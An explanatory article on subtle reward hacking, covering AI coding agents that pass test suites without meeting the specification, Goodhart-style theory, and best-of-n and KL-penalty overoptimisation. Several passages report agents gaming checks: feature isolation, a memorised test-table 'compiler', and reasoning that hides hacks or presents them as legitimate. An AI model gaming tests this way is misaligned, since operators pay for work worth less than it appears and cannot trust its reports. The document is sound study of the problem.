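# How subtle reward hacking reduces the value an AI system delivers to its operators

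## What is subtle reward hacking, and what does it cost an operator?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a measure of its work without serving the purpose the measure was chosen for. The measure may be a suite of automated tests, a rating from another model or the approval of a user. People find crude reward hacks quickly, but subtle ones pass every check that the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the system) ordinarily makes, so the operator keeps paying for work that is worth less than it appears. The size of the operator's loss can vary independently of how far the score overstates the work's value.

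### A firm, a coding agent and a test suite

Suppose a firm needs a small database program. It gives a written specification and fifty automated tests to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code with little supervision. The firm accepts the program when all fifty tests pass. Nobody reads the code, because there is too much of it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that once agents produce more code than any developer can review, the test suite becomes the only form of oversight. They built thirty programming tasks around this situation. One task is to build a database. The tests that the agent sees separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. A real customer's query does all of these at once, and a program can handle each operation correctly but still fail on the combination.

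The test result is a proxy, a score that stands in for what the firm wants. Realised value is what the program is worth to the firm once people have used it. Zhao and colleagues approximate realised value with held-out tests that the agent never sees. These tests use the features in combination and check only behaviour that the specification already requires.

A proxy can shape a system's work as well as grade it. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt many tasks, gives each attempt a number (the reward) and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-n selection uses the score without changing the model. For example, the firm might ask for sixteen versions of the program and keep the one that passes the most tests. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds a third method, rewriting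 a system's standing instructions to raise its score. These procedures can exploit a flaw in the score even if the system has no idea the flaw exists, because they keep whatever scored well.

### Where the concern comes from

Goodhart's law is the observation, older than machine learning, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. The name comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary management. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

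*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early description of the problem in AI systems. A designer writes down an objective that turns out to have an easy solution, one that formally satisfies the objective but defeats its purpose. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. A manager would soon notice that the robot was blind, but might not notice the covered mess. The paper lists objectives that are too expensive to check often as a separate problem. The firm with the database has both problems, since agents can game its tests and it cannot afford the review that would expose the gaming.

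Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extended the concern from single machines to whole societies. Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue whatever people can measure over short periods, which widens gaps such as the one between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. He predicted that people would patch these proxies for a while, but that the proxies would eventually stop tracking what they stand for, and that there may be no one moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong. By 2026, daily users were raising a similar complaint. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reported that AI outputs were improving faster in how good they seemed than in how good they were. The evidence in these texts consists of an imagined robot, a forecast and one heavy user's experience, with no measurement of the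 loss.

### Exploits, mistakes and sabotage

An agent could pass all fifty of the firm's tests by rewriting them so that they always pass. This exploit is blatant because the change log shows that the agent edited a file it should not have touched. The agent could instead write each database operation as a separate piece of code that shares no data with the others, so that joining and grouping each work alone but fail when combined. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern, which they call feature isolation, as well as more blatant ones, including a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

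Anyone who opened that file would see the trick, but a firm that reads only the test report would not. A subtle exploit is a reward hack that the operator's ordinary checks do not reveal, so the same exploit can be subtle for one operator and obvious to another.

Incompetence can produce the same program. An agent that tried to build one shared store of data and failed would also pass the fifty tests and break on the combined query. In principle, an operator can distinguish incompetence from reward hacking by adding combined queries to the tests and running the same agent again. If the new program works, the agent already had the ability, and the old tests gave it no reason to use it. If the new program still fails, the agent probably lacked the ability. The trial is imperfect because the new tests also give the agent information about what it had missed.

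Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between the visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that truly met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But they also found larger gaps for weaker models, as one would expect if much of the gap came from models being unable to build large systems. Their figure is a fair measure of how far the visible tests overrate a program, but it probably overstates how much of the gap is due to gaming.

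Sabotage is different again. A saboteur works to make the output worse, whereas in a reward hack the low value is a by-product of the high score. (Greenblatt, for one, does not think that intentional sabotage explains what he saw.)

Reviewers often cannot tell an exploit from a mistake by reading the transcript, the record of the agent's reasoning, commands and messages. An agent that builds its features in isolation as an exploit writes about them one at a time, and so does an agent that is merely bad at design. The written reasoning may also be a poor account of the code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that contained a reward hack while the reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate or even preventive. The model could still recognise the same mechanisms as reward hacks, but it rationalised their use when it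 evaluated its own actions.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and a separate model then classified what the agents had written in those runs. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In the other 277 it did neither, though a looser count found at least some sign of awareness in 629 of the 681. In 291 runs, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a success. Someone reading one of those transcripts can see what the agent did but can't tell whether it thought the shortcut was a valid method. The judges had already identified all of these runs as hacks, and an operator would start without that information.

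A program that breaks on combined queries costs the firm the same whether the model was incompetent or exploited the score, but the remedies differ. A more capable model may fix incompetence, while fixing an exploit requires a better way of scoring the work.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking what they describe as its first formal definition. It concerns policies, a policy being a rule (possibly with chance in it) for what the system does in each situation. Write P(π) for the average proxy score that policy π earns, and V(π) for its average true reward, which for an operator is realised value. The proxy is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

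P(π) < P(π′) and V(π) > V(π′).

Somewhere, in other words, there is a move that raises the proxy and lowers the value.

Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, all worth the same to the owner. If the robot earns one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If only the attic earns a point, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much.

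So some imperfect proxies are safe when the robot only picks a set of rooms. Their theorem shows that this safety disappears once the robot may use any stochastic policy, which lets it also act by chance. In the finite environments they study, a pair of rewards is then unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically.

A version of the argument works for the coding agent. Let perfect work score 1 and be worth 1, and let an empty file score 0 and be worth 0. Imagine a coin-tossing agent that delivers perfect work with probability λ and an empty file otherwise. Its average score is λ, and so is its average value. Now take an agent whose score and value disagree, say 0.9 and 0.4, and set λ halfway between, at 0.65. Moving from the coin-tosser to this agent raises the score from 0.65 to 0.9 and lowers the value from 0.65 to 0.4. Wherever score and value disagree, a coin-tosser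 fits in between. (Skalse and colleagues use this mixing argument for policies that can commit to one course at the start. Their proof for policies that look only at the present situation takes a more geometric route.)

The theorem provides almost no evidence about actual losses. A proxy counts as hackable if a harmful move exists, however small the harm and whether or not training would ever lead to that move. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2.51, and the robot gets one point per room. The proxy is hackable because the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen alone, but choosing them loses only 0.01 in value. The coin-tosser is also not a policy that any firm uses. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for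 any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the resulting policy does good or harm. The theorem does rule out a merely approximate proxy that stays safe under every possible kind of optimisation.

### Overstatement and loss

An operator needs magnitudes. Put the proxy and the realised value on a common scale, which for the firm can be dollars, and define

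overstatement of π = P(π) − V(π)

loss of π against α = V(α) − V(π)

where π is the system in use and α is a stated alternative. Wahi calls the overstatement a signed proxy gap and warns that it means nothing until the two quantities share a scale.

Suppose a program that fully meets the specification is worth $1,000 to the firm, and the firm assigns that value to any program that passes all fifty tests. The agent's program turns out to be worth $600, so the overstatement is $400. We can't calculate the loss yet, because we haven't specified what the firm would have had instead.

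| Alternative | Realised value of the alternative (dollars) | Loss from using the agent (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 550 | −50 (a gain) |
| The same model without the exploit | 850 | 250 |
| A human contractor, whose program is worth 950 but who charges 300 more | 650 | 50 |

The firm is better off than it was with the previous model, but it gets 250 dollars less than the present model could have delivered without the exploits. The previous model is the right comparison for deciding whether to upgrade, and the contractor is the right one for deciding whether to use an agent at all. The exploit-free model matters for deciding how much to spend on better tests, but it is the hardest of the three to observe because nobody has run it.

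The two formulas fit together. Substituting one into the other gives

loss = [P(α) − P(π)] + [overstatement of π − overstatement of α].

If the previous model's program passed tests worth 800 dollars, its overstatement was 250 dollars, and the loss is (800 − 1,000) + (400 − 250) = −50 dollars, as in the table. When both systems pass every test, the first bracket is zero and the loss equals the difference in overstatement, which the test report does not include.

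The second bracket also shows how a score can overstate value without causing any loss. If the suite gains a few tests that every program passes, and these add 100 dollars to every score, the addition cancels when programs are compared. Training or selection then favours the same programs as before. Wahi makes the point with a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Such a proxy could still hurt a firm that used the absolute score to set a price or a pass mark.

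In a production system that Wahi describes, a change to the instructions raised the pass rate from an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the outputs had taken on the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision in doing so did not change. By that measure, the operator neither gained nor lost anything compared with the old instructions. This is a single case from Wahi's own work.

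The size of an error also doesn't determine how much harm it does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The familiar harmful kind scores a bad output above the best one. But giving a bad output a mediocre score can also do harm, because training may stall near that output and the model then misses the improvement it would otherwise have made.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, which may be the model before that training. One of the paper's tests uses a simulated pandemic, in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The base policy had a true reward of −12.26, and optimising the proxy without constraint lowered it to −29.57, a loss of 17.31.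 When training penalised the policy for departing from the base policy's choice of actions, the median true reward was −12.20, about the same as the base policy's, so by the paper's definition there was no reward hacking. But this was still 9.55 below the −2.65 reached by a policy trained directly on the true reward.

Nobody can train on the true reward outside a simulation, so an operator would have no direct way to see the loss of 9.55. The operator may also be able to accept that loss. Marklund and colleagues object to judging systems by their distance from the best possible result, because a system can fall well short of it and still leave people better off than they would be with no system. They also object to using the base policy as the standard, because whoever does the analysis is free to choose it, and doing worse than a very good one need not be harmful.

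## How can a small or rare error in the reward become a large loss?

Developers usually check a score against trusted judgements on a sample of ordinary outputs before relying on it. A score that passes this check with an error rate of one in a hundred is often wrong about a much larger share of the outputs that training and selection favour. This is because they favour high scores, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the score is wrong.

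Economists call a version of this in auctions the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest bid wins, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to best-of-n selection. As the operator draws more outputs, the highest-scoring one becomes more likely to have a score far above its value.

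### One exploit in a hundred

Suppose that 99% of a model's outputs are honest attempts. Their value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores each one at its true value. The other 1% are exploits, which are worth 0 but get a perfect score of 1. The operator draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

If the draws include even one exploit, the operator ends up with an exploit, because no honest output reaches a score of 1. All n draws are honest with probability 0.99^n. In that case the operator keeps the best of n honest outputs, which is worth n/(n + 1) on average (1/2 for a single draw, 2/3 for the better of two, and so on). Realised value is therefore

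V(n) = 0.99^n × n/(n + 1).

The average score overstates this value by 1 − 0.99^n, the probability of ending up with an exploit, because an exploit adds 1 to the score and nothing to the value.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Average score | Realised value | Overstatement | Value if the model had no exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.918 | 0.822 | 0.096 | 0.909 |
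| 30 | 0.976 | 0.716 | 0.260 | 0.968 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.362 | 0.634 | 0.990 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.049 | 0.951 | 0.997 |

Selection helps a great deal at first. Value peaks at nine and ten draws, which tie exactly, and then falls. From 69 draws onwards, the operator would do better to take the model's first output. The average score keeps rising, so an operator who watches only the score will think that going from 10 draws to 100 improved the output slightly.

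The loss at n = 100 depends on the alternative:

- Against a single draw, it is 0.495 − 0.362 = 0.133.
- Against best-of-10, it is 0.822 − 0.362 = 0.460.
- Against best-of-100 from a model with no exploits, it is 0.990 − 0.362 = 0.628.

The operator could recover the 0.460 immediately by drawing fewer outputs, which would also save money. Recovering the 0.628 would take a model or a proxy that the operator doesn't have.

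This proxy would easily have passed a check on ordinary outputs, because its average error is 0.01 and it ranks two randomly chosen outputs correctly 98% of the time. Making the exploits rarer only delays the drop in value. If a fraction ε of outputs are exploits, value peaks at about 1/√ε draws. With one exploit in 10,000 outputs, value peaks at 0.980 after about 100 draws and falls to 0.37 by 10,000 draws.

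The score the proxy gives exploits matters at least as much as how common they are. Suppose the proxy gave them 0.9 instead of 1. Among 100 draws, at least one honest output almost always scores above 0.9, so exploits are almost never selected and the realised value is 0.990. The average error on ordinary outputs barely changes, from 0.010 to 0.009, but nearly all of the 0.628 loss disappears.

### Average error and optimisation pressure

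In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) point out that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the loss measured against the best policy available.

The example above proves a claim of this kind, that no average error above zero is small enough to rule out a regret close to 1. For any such error, that fraction of outputs could be exploits with perfect scores. With enough draws, realised value then falls towards 0, while the same selection from a model without exploits approaches 1.

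This argument fixes the error first and then lets the optimisation pressure (how strongly training or selection favours high scores) grow without limit. An operator who limits the pressure in advance can keep the loss small. For example, if one output in 10,000 is an exploit, an operator who never draws more than 100 outputs loses only about 0.01 compared with honest selection. We therefore can't tell how much loss an error rate will cause without knowing how strongly the score will be optimised.

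Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact formula for the relation. Line up a model's outputs from the lowest score to the highest, let u be the position in the line (from 0 to 1), and let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at that position. Then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At n = 1 every position has the same weight. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the top scores, and at n = 64 nearly half of it is on the top 1%. Best-of-n therefore depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores, and errors further down hardly matter. An error measure that averages over all outputs gives those top scores almost no weight.

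In practice, though, ordinary accuracy is more informative than this suggests. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of a reward model (a model trained to rate outputs, usually on comparisons made by people) and a task, using public data with 32 answers per question. They compared ways to predict where a limit on n will improve results on fresh data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their own measure, based on the top eighth of the scores, reached 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972. The data did not show that either was better. A 98%-accurate proxy can fail badly in theory, but the reward models that failed here tended to be poor at ranking ordinary answers as well. Pools of 32 answers provide little evidence about exploits that occur once in a thousand outputs.

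### The shape of the curve

Researchers had seen value rise and then fall under optimisation long before they had this theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its ratings as the true or "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

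They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, meaning the model before this optimisation. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities of output x under the new policy and the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical. A policy that always does what the reference policy does once in a hundred times is at log 100, or about 4.6 units (called nats). For best-of-n the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, about 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 3.6 at n = 100.

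Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how quickly the gains wear off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the reference. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, and report that the prediction held. Larger proxies gave smaller values of β. Using a larger policy barely changed the gap between proxy and gold reward.

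The main weakness is the gold model. A proxy from the same model family may resemble the gold model more than it resembles a person, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The language models are also several generations old, so the fitted coefficients have little bearing on current systems.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true value can change as optimization increases under best-of-n and related methods. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or fall from the start. In their analysis, the curve depends on whether true value rises or falls with the score at each end of the score range. In the opening example, value rises with the score among the honest outputs but drops sharply at the highest scores, so the curve rises and then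 falls.

Wahi illustrates the difference with a model that has only five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, best-of-n lowers true reward below its starting point.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim that for any bounded true reward, the curve has at most one turning point, which is too strong as stated. If it held, an operator could increase n until value first declined and then stop for good. But suppose the errors in the opening example fall at random, so that one output in a hundred, whatever its value, gets a bonus of 1 added to its score. Realised value is then 0.50 at n = 1, 0.87 at n = 10, 0.70 at n = 200 and 0.90 at n = 1,000. In the middle of this range, the pool tends to contain only one or two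 outputs with the bonus, and one of them wins whatever it is worth. At n = 1,000 the pool contains about ten, and the best of them wins.

Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that still holds in this case. The best-of-n curve can't change direction more times than Q(u) does. With random bonuses, Q changes direction twice. Stopping at the first decline is safe if Q has a single peak, which an operator would need to check.

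### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

With random bonuses, value recovers and eventually approaches 1, but with exploits it goes to 0. The errors are equally large and frequent in both cases, but the random bonuses are independent of value. Independent errors are the best case for optimisation, and much of the theory concerns how far this case extends.

Gao and colleagues work out the simplest version, in which the score is true value plus independent noise and both follow the normal distribution. Among outputs that score some amount above average, true value is also above average, by the fraction

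Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

of that amount. If the variances are equal, half of every extra point of score is real. The overstatement keeps growing as optimisation continues, but so does value. An operator in this position gets less than the score promises and still gains from every further step. Gao and colleagues' own curves did turn down, so they concluded that something else was at work. They mainly blamed outputs that had moved outside the range on which the proxy was trained. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, for instance, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

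Independence is not quite enough, because it also matters how often very large errors occur. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

To see why tails matter, suppose an output scores s. Its true value might be 1, which makes the error s − 1, or 0, which makes the error s. The table shows how many times more likely an error of s − 1 is than an error of s under three error distributions.

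| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (exponential tails, scale 1) | Power-law error (density proportional to 1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 10^43 | 2.7 | 1.03 |

A higher score is always stronger evidence that the output is good when errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law, a score of 100 is almost no evidence, because nearly every such score comes from an enormous error, and those fall on good and bad outputs alike. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-n when true value is bounded and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the value of the selected output approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With power-law errors, it eventually returns to the average of ordinary outputs,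 so the operator gains nothing over drawing a single output.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a policy against a reward model and usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Training then maximises average reward − β × KL, where KL measures how far the policy has moved and β is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas). Developers use the penalty because they expect the reward model to be reliable near the reference policy.

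This can work if the penalty has the right strength, but the right strength can't be determined from the score. In the example with one exploit in a hundred, the best policy under a penalty of β = 1/11 has a realised value of 0.82, about the same as best-of-10. Under a penalty of 1/100, half the outputs are exploits and the value is 0.49. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the penalty acted like stopping early in their experiments. It did not improve the gold reward achieved at a given distance, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

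Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Limiting the distance between the two therefore doesn't limit how much reward a policy can gain from heavy-tailed errors.

Their construction takes outputs with extreme rewards and makes them slightly more common. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² (for t above 1), and consider two altered policies:

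- In the first, 1% of outputs have errors above 1,000, compared with one in a million under the reference policy. Those errors average 2,000, so the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats.
- In the second, one output in 100,000 has an error above a million, compared with one in a trillion under the reference policy. The average score again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is now only 0.00015 nats.

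Repeating this with ever larger and rarer errors preserves the gain in score while the penalty shrinks toward zero. The policy differs from the reference policy on a share of outputs that also shrinks toward zero, so value barely changes unless it is itself heavy-tailed. By contrast, if the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200 nats from the reference policy.

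Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart": a policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward but delivers no more value than the reference policy. The policy may be no worse than the reference policy, even though the proxy reward can overstate its value by any amount. The operator has paid for training that added no value, and the loss is large only when compared with what a better proxy would have delivered.

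The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to move the policy far from the reference, in which case value may still rise. Best-of-n is also less vulnerable to this failure than RLHF with a penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the severe form doesn't arise under best-of-n when tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws. Best-of-n can only return outputs that the reference model has produced, so finding an error that occurs once in a trillion outputs would take about a trillion draws.

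Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises value without limit. To see which kind of tail real reward models have, they used two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one (Starling 7B-alpha) with 7 billion, to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result for Starling on random text.

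Sampling rarely produces text with extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would diverge from the reference policy by more than 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. In the theorem, a policy can gain enormous reward while diverging very little.

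The evidence is encouraging but limited. The two models were small and from several years ago, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues observed the tails of the reward but had to infer the tails of the error. They don't claim that future reward models will be light-tailed, and they say that the independence assumption "seems to be violated in practice".

### Errors that fall on bad outputs

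The failure of independence is probably the larger problem. Every exploit in the opening example has an error of exactly 1, and bounded errors are light-tailed. Value still collapses because the errors fall only on worthless outputs. At n = 1,000, realised value is 0.00004, but it would be 0.90 if the same errors fell at random.

Errors can cause a large loss even if they cancel out on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of value. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average value have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others have no error. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields outputs of average value, because the highest scores go to mediocre outputs that happen to have large positive errors.

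Gui and colleagues generalise this to normally distributed errors whose spread varies with value. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects outputs at the level of value where the spread is widest. If that level is the bottom of the range, enough selection yields the model's worst outputs. In their simulations of such cases, the largest decline left best-of-n well below a random choice. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

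For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. The difference in means decides whether a second draw helps. In the long run the spreads decide, because the highest of many draws grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero, and the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

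n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

This number is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. When the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 7 draws if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. Reducing that 1.5 to 1.25 raises the crossover to about 3,000 draws, and reducing it to 1.1 raises the crossover to more than 10^21, which no operator will ever reach.

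Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which Yano and colleagues take as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent in real use. Gui and colleagues' data suggest the problem is rarer, since the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of their 65 combinations.

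The two findings are compatible because a slightly wider spread of scores among wrong answers may have no visible effect in a pool of 32 answers but still reverse the result in a pool of 10,000. Yano and colleagues' variance figures therefore show that many reward models would fail under enough selection, but not that operators commonly apply that much.

All six of Gui and colleagues' bad combinations involved the same task, a set of Python programming problems. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others made results worse even with only two draws to choose between. One of these, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, reduced accuracy by 16.5 points. It may be the same one that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed.

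Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between an output's error and its true value also explains Gao and colleagues' curves. Outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike, so pushing for high scores could lower value even though no single error is enormous. They also list other possible explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

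### What decides which case an operator is in

For most operators, the ratio of exploits to good work among the highest-scoring outputs matters most. Suppose an agent's programs are scored by pass/fail tests, and 20% of its attempts are sound programs that pass every test, while 1% are exploits that also pass every test. Both get the same score, so about 5% of accepted programs are exploits, and drawing more attempts doesn't change that share. On a harder task, sound programs might make up only 0.1% of attempts. If exploits remain at 1% of attempts, they make up 91% of accepted programs, even though each exploit is no more serious than before.

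If exploits can outscore good work, as in the opening example, the outcome depends on how rare they are relative to the optimisation pressure. For best-of-n, the operator can compare n with the exploit rate. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand outputs will seldom appear in a sample of ten. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from a policy the previous round changed, so a behaviour that was once too rare to matter can become common. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because in their experiments reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, by that measure, for the same amount of optimisation.

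A pass rate or a rating out of ten has a maximum, so it can't produce the unlimited rewards in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, although an exploit can still get full marks. Profit has no maximum. A developer could cap it, but Kwa and colleagues point out that capped profits give a trading agent no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses, which may matter most to its owner.

The errors discussed so far are wrong scores for individual outputs. A proxy can also leave out a quality altogether, so that it ignores that quality in every output. The dependence between error and value can then grow as the system sacrifices the missing quality to improve the ones the proxy measures.

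An operator can look for dependence by comparing trusted judgements of the highest-scoring outputs with those of the average output. But the result holds only up to the amount of selection tested. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of outputs can show that value keeps rising beyond the size of that pool. An error too rare to appear among 32 outputs could determine the result when selecting from 10,000.

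## What happens to the qualities that the reward leaves out?

A score that leaves out some quality can lead to a large loss even if it is right about everything it measures. Unlike the loss from selecting on scoring errors, this loss can occur when no output has a wrong score. The outputs also don't need to contain anything a reviewer would call cheating.

### Ten hours of work

Suppose the firm's coding agent has ten hours to build the database. It spends *a* hours on the features that the fifty tests cover and the remaining *b* hours on integration (making those features work together), which no test covers. The score is *a*. The program is worth √(*a* × *b*), so it is worth nothing if the agent spends all ten hours on either task.

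| Hours on tested features (a) | Hours on integration (b) | Score | Value if √(a × b) | Value if the smaller of a and b | Value if a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 | 0 | 10 |

As the agent moves from an even split to nine hours on the work the reward measures and one on integration, the score rises from 5 to 9 while the value falls from 5 to 3, so the score overstates the value by 6. Moving the first hour away from integration lowers the value by only 0.1, but moving the last hour lowers it by 3. An operator who sees no harm from slight neglect of integration therefore can't assume that slightly more neglect will also be harmless.

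The agent doesn't have to intend any of this, because training favours whichever attempts score higher. A reviewer who read the log of the nine-and-one attempt would find nine hours of competent work on features that the firm had asked for. (The isolated database features that Zhao and colleagues found are a case of neglected integration, whatever produced them.)

If the value is a + b, every split is worth 10, so neglecting one quality loses no value. This might describe an agent that writes two unrelated reports, only one of which anyone grades. If the value is the smaller of a and b, the nine-and-one split is worth 1, while an even split is worth 5. The hours and the scores are identical in all these cases, so the loss depends on how much the rest of the work needs the omitted quality to be worth anything.

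If the values of the two kinds of work are simply added, the operator avoids a loss only if the tenth hour on a task achieves as much as the first. Suppose instead that each kind of work has diminishing returns and the program is worth √a + √b, where a and b are the hours spent on each. An even split of ten hours is then worth 4.47, while spending all ten on tested features is worth 3.16. The operator loses 29% of the value, compared with all of it when the value is the product of the two kinds of work.

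### Weaker incentives on what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem in economics, starting from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills that the tests covered. A footnote mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography classes. A school can discipline a teacher for that, but it has no similar grounds to discipline one who simply spends more lessons on tested skills.

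In their main model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate, α, times measured performance. The burden of the work depends only on the worker's total effort, so an extra hour is equally burdensome on either task. If α is positive, the worker therefore does best by spending every hour on the measured task and none on the unmeasured one.

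The model also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that they don't mind how they divide their time within that amount, so they are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

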